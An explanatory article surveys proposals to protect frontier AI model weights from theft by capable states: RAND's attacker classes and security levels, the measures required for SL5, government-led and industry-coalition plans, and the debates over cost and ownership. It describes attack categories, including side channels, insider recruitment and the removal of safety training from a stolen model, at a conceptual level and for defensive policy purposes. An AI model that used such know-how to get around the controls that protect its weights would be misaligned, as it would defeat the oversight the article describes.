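# Proposals for a public-private program to secure frontier AI model weights against the most capable states

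## Model weights, security levels and why the highest level is missing

Since 2024, researchers, think tanks and an industry coalition in the United States have proposed programs to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing the most capable AI models. Most of these proposals aim for Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the nonprofit research organization RAND published in May 2024. An AI company at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority theft attempts by the world's most capable states. No company could reach that level when RAND defined it. The proposals differ on how to reach SL5, and above all on how much of the work a government has to do.

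A thief trying to steal an AI model is after the file that contains its weights. A model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in that function that training gradually adjusts until the outputs become useful. The weights store what the model has learned. By 2024, those of a leading model already filled terabytes of storage. Security specialists call copying such a file out of a protected system without permission "exfiltration". The companies that train the most capable models of their time are called "frontier developers".

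### What a thief gets

Producing the weights is the expensive part. RAND cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which exclude much of the spending on talent and infrastructure. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) at 2024 prices. A thief also has to know the model's architecture, or how the parts of the function fit together, but may be able to infer much of it from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, called these remaining needs "fairly small potatoes" in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

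A model that costs little per word to run may still need more hardware than a laptop. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run on commercial data-center infrastructure. The thief who can do most with a stolen frontier model is therefore one who already owns or can rent a great many chips, such as a major state.

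Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Companies monitor the requests that customers send to their models, but they cannot monitor a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. The thief can also soon remove the refusals that developers train into a model. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how the nonprofit Palisade Research removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

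For economic competition, Nevo saw some force in the argument that a stolen model loses its value when a better one comes out, though even there a theft could give the thief years of advantage. The argument has very little force for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to the next one. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: Meta's language model, which appeared online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

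RAND focused on weights partly because they hold so much value in one place, and partly because a defender has a fair chance of protecting them. A file of several terabytes takes time to move, and a company can cap how fast data leaves a building. Few people need to read the file. Most researchers and customers want only the model's answers, which a company can provide through a narrow interface. The architecture is harder to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers have to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

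The techniques that drive AI progress are even harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's method to these techniques, and participants in its workshop said that some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen technique can improve every later model that a rival trains, which in some respects makes it worth more than any single set of weights. But the rival needs chips, data and engineers to exploit it, while a stolen weight file works immediately.

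Giving many people read access to the weights is risky even when each of them seems trustworthy. Nevo described a hypothetical company that gives 50 employees full access and is 98 percent sure that each one is honest. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, which leaves a nearly two-in-three chance of a leak.

### RAND's attackers and levels

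RAND's team interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies and two specialists in insider threats. The team used the interviews and the published literature to compile 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. It included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that remained secret.

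The 38 vectors range from guessing passwords to military takeover and fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, abusing stolen credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model to imitate the original's outputs without accessing the original's weights. The other four cover hard-to-reach networks and stray signals, physical entry, the supply chain, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and job candidates planted by a foreign intelligence service.

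RAND then defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity", or OC.

| Class | Typical attacker | Rough ceiling for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with some security training, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
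| OC4 | Leading state services, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus infrastructure built up over decades |

The classes rank operations rather than countries. A top state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, so a company's exposure depends on how much that state wants its weights.

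Experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker from 1 to 5, and some of them debated the scores in workshops. The scores are for a victim with only the security of an average technology company. RAND generally assigned a defense to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters, then adjusted the results with the experts. Eight of the 38 attacks were rated likely infeasible for OC1 through OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered them.

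Each security level should stop the attacker class of the same number, and each includes all the protections of the levels below it. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo count 167 recommended measures in total.

SL1 stops amateurs, and a company gets much of this protection by using modern platforms, reputable cloud providers and multifactor login. SL2 stops most opportunistic professionals by applying the industry's best practices everywhere and keeping the weights on servers, not laptops, but it does not cover insiders. SL3 adds protection against insiders and crime syndicates, mainly by giving fewer people access and letting them use the weights only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state services. It moves the weights to separate machines whose hardware limits total output to a small share of the file per year. In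 RAND's example the limit is 5 percent, so a full copy would take 20 years. The chips also use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. Such chips can usually also provide attestation, a cryptographic proof of which hardware and software they are running.

RAND described its feasibility scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not as measurements. The experts gave similar estimates for weaker attackers and for the first two levels. They disagreed more about state attackers, which SL4 and SL5 are meant to counter, and some doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND thought the scores might well be too low, because many of the national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, a claim that readers without a security clearance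 cannot check.

### The SL5 benchmark, item by item

RAND worded SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. It says a system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The SL5 benchmark adds 17 measures to everything in SL4, and nearly all of them assume an attacker who has already broken through at least one defense.

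First, for training and for research that needs the weights themselves, the company keeps every copy on a network completely isolated from the outside world (an air gap). Outside connections need approval and are allowed only for critical production uses; everyone else works on site. Several people must review anything that leaves, and staff carry it out in encrypted form on small media that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave across all channels, so a one-terabyte file would take 20 months to get out. The limit is meant to constrain both people with legitimate access and malware that has got inside.

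A sealed network cannot serve paying customers, so RAND allowed a second form of storage. Banks and certificate authorities already use hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that hold secret keys and calculate with them but never reveal them. RAND proposed a version for AI that would hold the weights, answer requests, permit some limited further training and have no function that outputs the weights. No individual or group could access the weights any other way. RAND judged this far more robust than anything else in its report, but knew of no existing device of this kind.

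Two of the measures deal with the physical signals that computers leak. Power use, heat, sound, radio emissions and timing all vary with the calculation in progress. Nevo's example is RSA, a common encryption method. Multiplying two numbers uses a different amount of electricity from squaring one, so someone who tracks the power can work out the secret key within minutes. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its standards against spying through stray signals. Lahav and Nevo recount that governments began reading machines' electromagnetic emissions some four decades before a researcher named Van Eck published a way of doing it in 1985. SL5 therefore adds noise and delays to the protected system's outside connections. It also requires constant inference time, so the time the model takes to compute an answer does not depend on the values of its weights and an attacker can learn nothing about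 them by timing it.

At SL4, RAND moves the most critical protections from software into hardware, because a capable state will have a supply of software flaws that nobody else knows about. Those protections then depend on the hardware being correct, which is the reason to formally verify it. Formal verification means mathematically proving that a component meets its specification in every case, not only in the cases someone tested.

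Companies normally keep some way to restore access when an employee loses a password or a security key, but an impostor can use it too. SL5 therefore allows no recovery process for any key that protects the weights, so if the key is lost, the data are lost as well.

The restrictions on suppliers are meant to counter attacks that arrive inside a trusted product. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, intruders compromised one software firm's update system and used it to plant hidden entry points in 18,000 organizations. SL5 requires a company to write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source. RAND gives the national security community as an example. Hardware developed outside the company needs continuous vetting and an equally reliable recommendation.

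Supervised access means that nobody, however senior, works with the system alone, so bribing or threatening a single employee is not enough to steal the weights. Armed guards stand watch at all times. Staff inspect every device on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. Technicians physically remove or disable cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts, because an intruder could reverse a software setting. The site needs protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented information. An intelligence community directive, ICD 705, sets the rules for such buildings, though RAND did not think government accreditation necessary. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support to make extortion harder.

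A standing team of top specialists also searches everything the system uses for zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. Security takes priority over availability, so if the service goes down and the quick repair would require plugging an outside device into the isolated network, the service stays down.

The last requirement is eight independent security layers. RAND counts a layer as independent only if the defenders believe it would hold after all the others had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the system. SL3 requires two such layers and SL4 requires four. RAND's reasoning is that OC5 attackers produce zero-days and surprises so quickly that defenders must expect to lose several layers without noticing. RAND does not explain how it derived the number eight, which is double the figure for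 SL4.

### Out of reach in 2024

Two of RAND's conclusions about this benchmark led to most of what came later. One was that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible." RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary parts did not exist. The sealed device for AI was only an idea, and the confidential computing then available on AI chips did not protect against physical attack. Other parts existed but would take years to put in place, because companies would have to rethink how they build data centers.

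RAND also wrote that it had avoided measures that need novel research or whose feasibility is unknown, which would mean that reaching SL5 takes only development and money. The sealed device may not fit that description, because it raises two questions that look like research problems. RAND left open how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the device's outputs or gradients (the correction signals that training produces), and whether such devices could keep their weights synchronized across many chips during training.

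RAND also concluded that a company would probably need help from the national security community to carry out all the SL5 measures. Several of the measures depend on it. Under the benchmark, companies would go to the security agencies for guidance on tamperproof enclosures and to "relevant government bodies" for the full specifications of top-secret protection. They would also rely on the national security community for trusted software and a short list of trusted hardware makers. A private firm can hire guards and buy shielding, but learning what the best foreign services can do is much harder because the people who know work for governments.

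The gap was still open in 2025, when Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against top-priority operations by the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the web page of an industry coalition, also places current best practice at frontier developers below SL5.

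RAND went no further than the companies. Its report covers what AI developers can do to improve their own security and places action by governments outside its scope. The levels carry no judgment about which models need which protection, either. So in 2024 a policymaker could learn from RAND that companies would probably not reach SL5 by themselves, and could not learn who ought to help them, under what authority, by what date or at whose expense. The later proposals try to supply those answers. Several of them aim at optionality, which means having the facilities, hardware and staff ready so that a company can switch SL5 on quickly if the need arises, without living under its restrictions now. In order of date:

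- **February 2024:** Ladish, working from RAND's short interim report, suggests a public-private partnership.
- **March 2025:** The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit cross-industry group, forms to give US developers the option of SL5.
- **2025:** Nevo proposes a national sprint of two to three years under White House leadership, in an essay for the think tank IFP.
- **March 2026:** Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out the Task Force's first draft standard, which confines the weights to isolated inner zones called Weight Enclaves and aims at readiness by 2028 or 2029.

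## A national program led by the government

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank on innovation policy, is the most detailed plan for a US government effort that leaves frontier AI development to private companies. Nevo proposes two to three years of coordinated federal work to make SL5 available as an option.

Nevo writes that if national security came to depend tomorrow on keeping AI systems away from a hostile state, the United States would still be years from being able to do it. A company can discover a dangerous capability in a model it has just finished training, while a secure data center takes years to design and build. Someone therefore has to start building before anyone knows whether the country will need the result. The argument for a government program also depends on Nevo's claims that companies will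 not prepare on their own and that preparing does not slow AI progress.

### Why companies would stop short

A company deciding whether to buy a security measure compares its price with the loss it expects to avoid, which is the reduction in the chance of a theft multiplied by what the theft would cost the company. A theft can cost everyone else far more. If a measure's price is higher than the expected loss it saves the company but lower than the expected loss it saves everyone combined, the measure is worth having, but the company has no financial reason to buy it. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an American AI system for use in a future war, which would not affect the company's profits until the war came.

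Competition adds to the problem, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Ladish made this point in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, and called it a tragedy of the commons. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but warned that the estimate was not well calibrated. Even at half that figure, a company that paid alone would struggle to stay at the frontier.

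Nevo cites what the companies had promised by 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which does not cover crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI, in Nevo's reading, committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, describes how OpenAI responded to a significant breach in 2023. The company judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government and chose not to notify the authorities, so it decided alone a matter in which the government had an obvious interest.

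In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how to get developers to adopt stronger security, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out, however, that the companies already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their models, and plenty of money and talent to do it. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic tightened its protections in 2025 after it could not rule out that a new Claude model would help someone develop biological weapons. Google did the same under its own voluntary policy when a Gemini model approached its threshold for help with damaging cyberattacks. But Mitch and colleagues also cite former employees who described a lax approach to security at frontier companies, and they found that the published policies differ in their thresholds and promised controls.

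Ladish's version of the market argument fits this mixed record better than Nevo's because Ladish specifies roughly how much security companies have an incentive to build. In Ladish's view, companies might have enough reason to reach SL3, and a few of them SL4, but are very unlikely to reach SL5.

Nevo's backdoor example also overstates the gap for theft. A company bears more of the harm when a thief copies its weights, the product of its largest investment, than when someone plants a dormant backdoor. It loses customers if a competitor sells access to the stolen model, but not if an intelligence service keeps the model for its own hacking. SL5 is meant to stop thieves of the second kind, so Nevo's market argument still holds for the cases it needs to cover.

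Even so, a market failure does not by itself justify a government building anything. US regulators have answered similar failures in nuclear power, chemicals and health care with security rules, and the payment card industry wrote rules for itself. A construction program makes more sense for SL5 because companies cannot buy it. Ordering them to install it would achieve little while some of the parts do not yet exist and intelligence agencies hold much of the knowledge.

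### Whether preparation is free

Nevo writes that optionality "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress." This seems to conflict with the argument about competition, which works only if security slows a company down. The two claims are compatible if operating under SL5 causes nearly all of the slowdown and preparing for it causes very little.

Work under SL5 would certainly be slow, given the sealed network and supervised access. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, predicts that state-proof security would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". That is an objection to deploying SL5, whereas Nevo recommends only having it ready.

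Nobody can quickly upgrade an ordinary data center to SL5. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the company Gladstone AI, that several teams studying whether an existing data center could reach this level had tentatively concluded that it could not. For example, the physical separation between servers and outer walls has to be part of the building's original design. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, slides on a RAND design exercise, likewise saw "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose site.

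If they are right, being fully ready to use SL5 requires separate buildings with their own chips, power supply and staff, finished before anyone is sure they are needed. Those inputs are scarce. Harris and Harris found that gas turbines were sold out and other key components were on back-order for years. A large secure site would compete for supplies, and for some engineers, with the sites where companies train and run their models. It could partly make up for this by running government workloads until it is needed. Nevo's claim is therefore sound for research, planning and small pilots, but too strong for full-scale construction, which would more plausibly slow AI progress modestly than not at all.

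Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was willing to accept slower AI progress in exchange for better security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that if security measures slowed every American company by 10 percent, the country would still keep 90 percent of its progress as an advantage over China, compared with nothing if spies stole everything at once.

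The numbers are illustrative, and the comparison assumes total leakage. More generally, if a rival obtains a fraction *f* of American progress when security is weak, the United States keeps 1 − *f* as its advantage. If strong security stops the leaks but slows work by a fraction *s*, it keeps 1 − *s*. Strong security therefore leaves the United States with a larger advantage whenever *f* is greater than *s*. If security slows work by 10 percent, it is worthwhile even if only a fifth of the progress would otherwise leak. If it slows work by 50 percent, more than half would have to leak. Much of the disagreement about living under SL5 is about the sizes of *f* and *s*, which nobody has measured.

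Aschenbrenner's other reply supports Nevo more directly. He argued that the government will demand a crackdown sooner or later, and that companies that have tightened security step by step will lose less time than those that have to do everything at once.

### The agencies and their jobs

Under Nevo's plan, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, would coordinate the agencies. The work falls into five areas.

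| Area | Who would do what |
|---|---|
| Software | The National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber agency CISA help companies audit their code; the defense research agency DARPA develops ways to harden and verify it |
| Hardware | DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund research; CISA or the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, runs test beds; Commerce's export control bureau maps the supply chain |
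| Personnel | CISA designs staff screening with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, and access controls with CAISI |
| Facilities | CAISI and the Defense and Energy Departments study feasibility; Defense or Energy then leads construction, with Homeland Security and Commerce |
| Integrated security operations | The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack the systems as a test; the intelligence agencies collect and share warnings about threats |

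Only a government can do some of these jobs. For instance, US agencies have declined to share some of their anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive, and Nevo wants them to license or release what they can.

The plan has many participants, and nobody below the White House is in charge of all of it. Nevo anticipates that coordination might be slow to arrive, and argues that each action would improve security even if an agency did it alone. That makes the plan easier to start, but improving security is a weaker goal than reaching SL5. A supply-chain map or a better code audit can help a company at SL3, but SL5 requires every layer to hold on its own, so a program that finished four of the five areas would still not achieve it.

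### A study, a pilot and then a national site

The facilities work is the core of the sprint and has three stages. In the first, CAISI and the Defense and Energy Departments would study the feasibility of an SL5 data center. They would check whether any existing government or commercial site could be converted, write detailed construction requirements, and determine which legal authorities and operating arrangements the project needs. The preliminary findings that Harris and Harris reported suggest that no existing site will be suitable.

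Next, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would fund, direct or carry out small pilot projects. These sites would run finished models but would not do pretraining, the long first phase of training that uses the most chips. Running a model is easier to isolate than training one. The pilots would test individual SL5 components, train staff and run sensitive work for government clients. They would also take in, on an emergency basis, any model found after training to be critical to protect.

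This stage has become more credible since Nevo wrote. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a strategy for purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them through data diodes (devices that let data pass in one direction only) and relies on formal verification for the most important components. RAND concluded that such a center "can be implemented today using proven technologies", which for this one use replaces its 2024 judgment that SL5 was out of reach. The center has to run fixed software and allow few connections and very little physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security work, emergency response and pilots, and accepts that these limits make it unsuitable for much else.

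A model reaches the emergency shelter only after being trained at a less secure site, a weakness that better engineering at the pilot site cannot remove. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights before the move, the shelter cannot protect that version, though it would still protect later versions and the data that government users feed in. The protection is complete only if the foreign state was not yet interested in the model, or had tried and failed to get it.

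The last stage would be a full-scale SL5 site. The Defense or Energy Department would lead its construction jointly with AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and specialized builders. Nevo puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the site and public-private partnerships would operate it, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories, where the government typically owns the land and buildings and a university, company or nonprofit runs the lab under contract. Only vetted people needed to operate the site could enter.

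### Earlier plans for a partnership

Nevo's division of labor had been developing for more than a year. In the 2024 talk, Ladish argued that neither governments nor companies could secure frontier AI alone. Governments have the best attackers, so only they can tell a company whether its defenses would hold against a top state. They can also post armed guards and screen staff in ways that hiring law forbids for private employers. But Ladish thought most of the strongest defensive engineers worked at technology companies, which also understand AI systems better and can pay more.

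Ladish's examples of state espionage also show the limits of a partnership. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35 fighter's intellectual property, and China stole many of the designs by breaking into less secure companies on the project and moving from them to others. Chinese hackers also took 22 million personnel records from the government, including intimate details that people disclosed to get security clearances. The F-35 was a government-led program with private contractors, much like the arrangement Ladish went on to recommend. Ladish concluded that involving many participants creates many weak points, and saw this as a reason to concentrate the work in fewer places.

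Ladish did not know what the partnership should look like, but thought the government might secure the computing facilities and that some form of partial nationalization might follow. Ladish also worried about giving a government monopoly control over such a powerful technology, and wanted ways to hold that government accountable.

Institute for Progress (2025), the think tank's March 2025 submission for the government's planned AI Action Plan, is more specific about how to bring companies in. It proposes "Special Compute Zones", regions where federal agencies would speed up permits and help with power for AI sites of at least five gigawatts. In return, companies would have to meet security requirements. A White House "AI Infrastructure Czar" would oversee the zones. *Compute in America*, a talk on the same plan, argues that companies want faster and more certain access to energy, and that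 the government can ask for adequate security in exchange.

IFP also wanted the Defense Department to build and run a pilot AI cluster, but at SL4, which no AI training data center had reached and which IFP thought achievable within a few years. Nevo's essay, which the same think tank published later that year, raised the target to SL5 and made the government the owner of the final site. It does not include the earlier plan's bargain, under which a company that accepted tight security would get electricity sooner than its rivals. This is a loss, because the sprint does not explain why a company would accept the restrictions once the option exists. A company that switched on SL5 alone would still be at a competitive disadvantage.

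### Moving frontier development inside

Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI would move the development of the most advanced AI into a project that the state secures. This goes well beyond Nevo's plan, in which the state prepares a protected place and the companies continue developing models as before.

The best reason for a national program is that a secure site for finished weights leaves the techniques behind them exposed. Aschenbrenner thought these techniques needed strong protection years before the weights did, since companies were already inventing the methods that future systems would use. Thousands of people had access to important secrets, with almost no background checks. Protecting the techniques requires controlling where researchers work, whom they talk to and what they may read. Aschenbrenner would have all research staff work in rooms built for classified material, under constant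 monitoring and with less freedom to leave, and require several people to sign off before anyone runs any code. Data centers that only run models would get the same protection as those that train them.

Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed senior security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made stealing them its first priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project would reduce the chance of theft to single digits. This is one person's estimate, with no published method.

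In *The Project*, a later chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner expected this to lead to some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at a broadly human level. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less "voluntarily", Congress would provide trillions for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. Aschenbrenner did not think this required literal nationalization. A joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government might be enough, with a relationship to the Defense Department like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

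Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, and its political predictions have fared poorly so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by Dubach, found that by May 21, 2026 there had been no merger and no trillions from Congress, though most of the technological predictions it checked were holding up. The forecast's deadline has not passed, so that verdict is provisional. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online reply to forecasts of this kind, observes that electricity, steel and computing are all vital to armed forces, yet the government merely buys them. This comparison is a stronger argument against outright nationalization than against a joint venture on the Boeing model, in which the companies stay private.

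Aschenbrenner also wanted the state in charge for reasons unrelated to theft. He argued that a chief executive should not command what may become the most powerful weapon in existence, and that companies in a race may neglect safety. These arguments may be right, but they are separate from his claim that security alone is nearly enough to make the government project necessary. Nevo's plan is a counterexample to that claim where the weights are concerned, because the state would protect them without taking over development.

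Harris and Harris spent a year asking how such a project could work in practice. Like Nevo, they want to start with small prototypes, beginning with a single AI chip or a group of eight, that testers can attack and engineers can quickly redesign. If one department is to own the project, they think it should be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and nuclear security. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that any department could run frontier AI development from day to day. The companies would therefore do the technical work while the government supervised them, paying particular attention to security and the chain of command. The government would pay for security and oversight, and private investors would keep funding capabilities in return for a share of the proceeds.

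Harris and Harris argue that in a race, protecting weights from theft also requires protecting data centers from sabotage, which RAND's 2024 security levels do not cover. They reason that if an adversary disables the one secure site, its owner must either stop work or move the models somewhere less secure, where the adversary can steal them. They acknowledge that this argument does not hold if neither side is racing, since a country can then pause and keep its weights in storage. A special forces operator told them that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data center, and the site's security lead estimated that repairs would take six months to a year.

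Harris and Harris go furthest on offense, and see no workable version of the project without active operations against China's AI efforts from the start. Nevo doesn't propose such operations; the counterintelligence in the sprint consists of collecting and sharing warnings. Harris and Harris concede that offensive operations risk escalation, but reply that building superintelligence would provoke an adversary anyway. Even if that is so, the existing risk doesn't make it wise to add to it. A government could build every secure facility in their report without carrying out offensive operations.

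Their evidence is hard to assess because most of the more than 100 specialists they interviewed are unnamed, and they blacked out many of the passages that describe specific weaknesses. The claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier company rests largely on these interviews and on publicly known cases of attempted or successful spying, none of which shows that every company has lost its secrets. The engineering advice deserves more confidence because RAND's later work also favors purpose-built sites and early prototypes.

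*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for such a program. The act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defense and gives the president some control over the distribution of essential supplies. The government could claim enough of the country's computing power to effectively prevent anyone else from training a frontier model, without formally taking over any company.

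### Owners, triggers and money

Under Nevo's proposal, the government would own the full-scale site, but Nevo does not say who would own the models inside it. The essay allows for agencies to receive systems from AI companies and protect them, or for the companies to use the new tools themselves. If a company moves its best model into a government building, someone has to decide who may run it and for what purposes, whether the company can take it out again, and who bears the loss if a spy steals it. National laboratories show how the building could be operated, but their example does not settle the rights of a company whose main commercial asset is inside. Harris and Harris suggest returning the profits to the private investors if a model is safe to sell. Companies are unlikely to volunteer their models before they know the terms, so the feasibility study would have to address ownership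 as well as construction.

The trigger is equally vague. SL5 would matter "if and when" AI systems develop strategically important capabilities, and a future government might then require it, encourage it or leave it to the companies. Nevo doesn't name a test or an official who would decide. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, lists possible thresholds, including a model's capacity for autonomous decisions and strategic planning, and would have a White House task force of executives, scientists and security officials set the threshold. Aschenbrenner advises keeping American security ahead of China's actual efforts at theft, which implies tightening it in response to intelligence about the attacker as well as tests of the model. A capability test is easier to write into a rule, but a model can pass it on the day its training run ends, after its weights have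 already been at the less secure site for months.

As of August 2026, there was no public sign of an appropriation for any of Nevo's three stages, including the feasibility study. The visible federal activity was standards work. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards agency, analyzes threats and security gaps at AI data centers and makes basic recommendations. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out the AI Action Plan's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST (2026) also held a workshop in July whose program included the SL5 Task Force and RAND. RAND paid for its design of a secure inference center with its own income and philanthropic gifts, and was still urging others to begin detailed design and prototyping.

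## An industry coalition that prepares the option

Some of the preparation for SL5 does not need federal money, and an industry group has already begun it. The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank that brings together technology companies and policymakers to work on security problems. The task force wants American AI developers to have the option of SL5 and leaves each company to decide whether and when to use it.

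The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) incubated the group with support from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to IST's *2025 Annual Report*. Lisa Thiergart, previously a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran it with Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive. The group had about 40 members in May 2025, and more than 100 people had taken part by the end of the year.

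The coalition's members work in two tracks. The executive track consists of decision-makers from AI companies, data-center operators and chip makers, as well as national security figures and government representatives. They set the direction and identify what would keep a company from adopting SL5. The technical track does the engineering. Its members include government specialists and security staff from frontier developers, and its five working groups cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

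The people thanked in the group's draft standard include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The drafters could therefore consult people who would have to run such a system, and at least one who knows how a top state attacks. But Thiergart and colleagues caution that being listed does not imply endorsement, and a security officer's advice doesn't commit the company to spend money.

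The draft sets a goal of activation within six months of a company's decision. The Institute for Security and Technology has also published periods of three to six months, on its page about the group, and one to three months, in the staff biography *Lisa Thiergart*. Nobody has tested any of these figures. All are far too short for construction, so the buildings, chips and trained staff would have to be in place beforehand. The months after the decision would go to moving models and people in.

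The group also has a view on what security AI companies could accept. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that the government's usual methods for secret work fit the industry badly. Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, official clearances take too long, and strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much. Most frontier engineers also would not agree to move to a data center in the desert. Thiergart proposed adapting government methods where possible and inventing substitutes elsewhere. Aschenbrenner's project, by contrast, would move the core researchers to a secure location.

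The Task Force does not replace government involvement. Thiergart said in the same talk that SL5, unlike lower levels, requires industry and government to build a solution together. Thiergart also suggested that policymakers could reward companies for reaching SL4 or SL5 with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, a bargain similar to the one in IFP's Special Compute Zones.

### What has to start first

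The first version of the standard, dated March 2026, covers only measures with long lead times, because the goal is for a company to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. If a component takes *L* months to obtain, someone has to order it *L* − 6 months before the decision. Work on a building that takes three years has to start two and a half years ahead. Measures that take less than six months, such as a new rule about passwords, can wait until the company decides.

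Chips may involve even longer delays than construction. A chip maker has to include security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. If a developer discovers after tapeout that the chip lets its host machine read protected memory, it has to wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell developers to negotiate with chip makers while the architecture can still change. Staff programs are also slow to build, because a company needs people who can vet and monitor employees before it has anyone to vet.

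The Task Force wrote its requirements as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of security controls. Many entries in the catalog have blanks for the user to fill in. For example, one control requires access vestibules (small rooms with two interlocking doors) at locations the organization chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area. Elsewhere, the overlay leaves the catalog's text unchanged and adds guidance beneath it.

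Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for this format: high-security organizations already use the catalog and have tested it in practice, a company that follows it has less to change, and readers can see exactly where SL5 goes beyond existing rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a separate analysis of gaps in current standards, also recommends starting from a proven NIST baseline until an AI-specific standard exists.

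Version 0.1 has 43 controls in ten families. Ten of the controls mostly refer the reader to NIST's existing guidance on supply chains, so the new material mostly covers networks, chips, buildings and staff. The complete standard is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's rules for cloud services that handle information classified as Secret. An online tool, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, lets a company start from that baseline and add controls for further assumptions, such as that the AI might act as an insider threat or that the construction firm can't be trusted.

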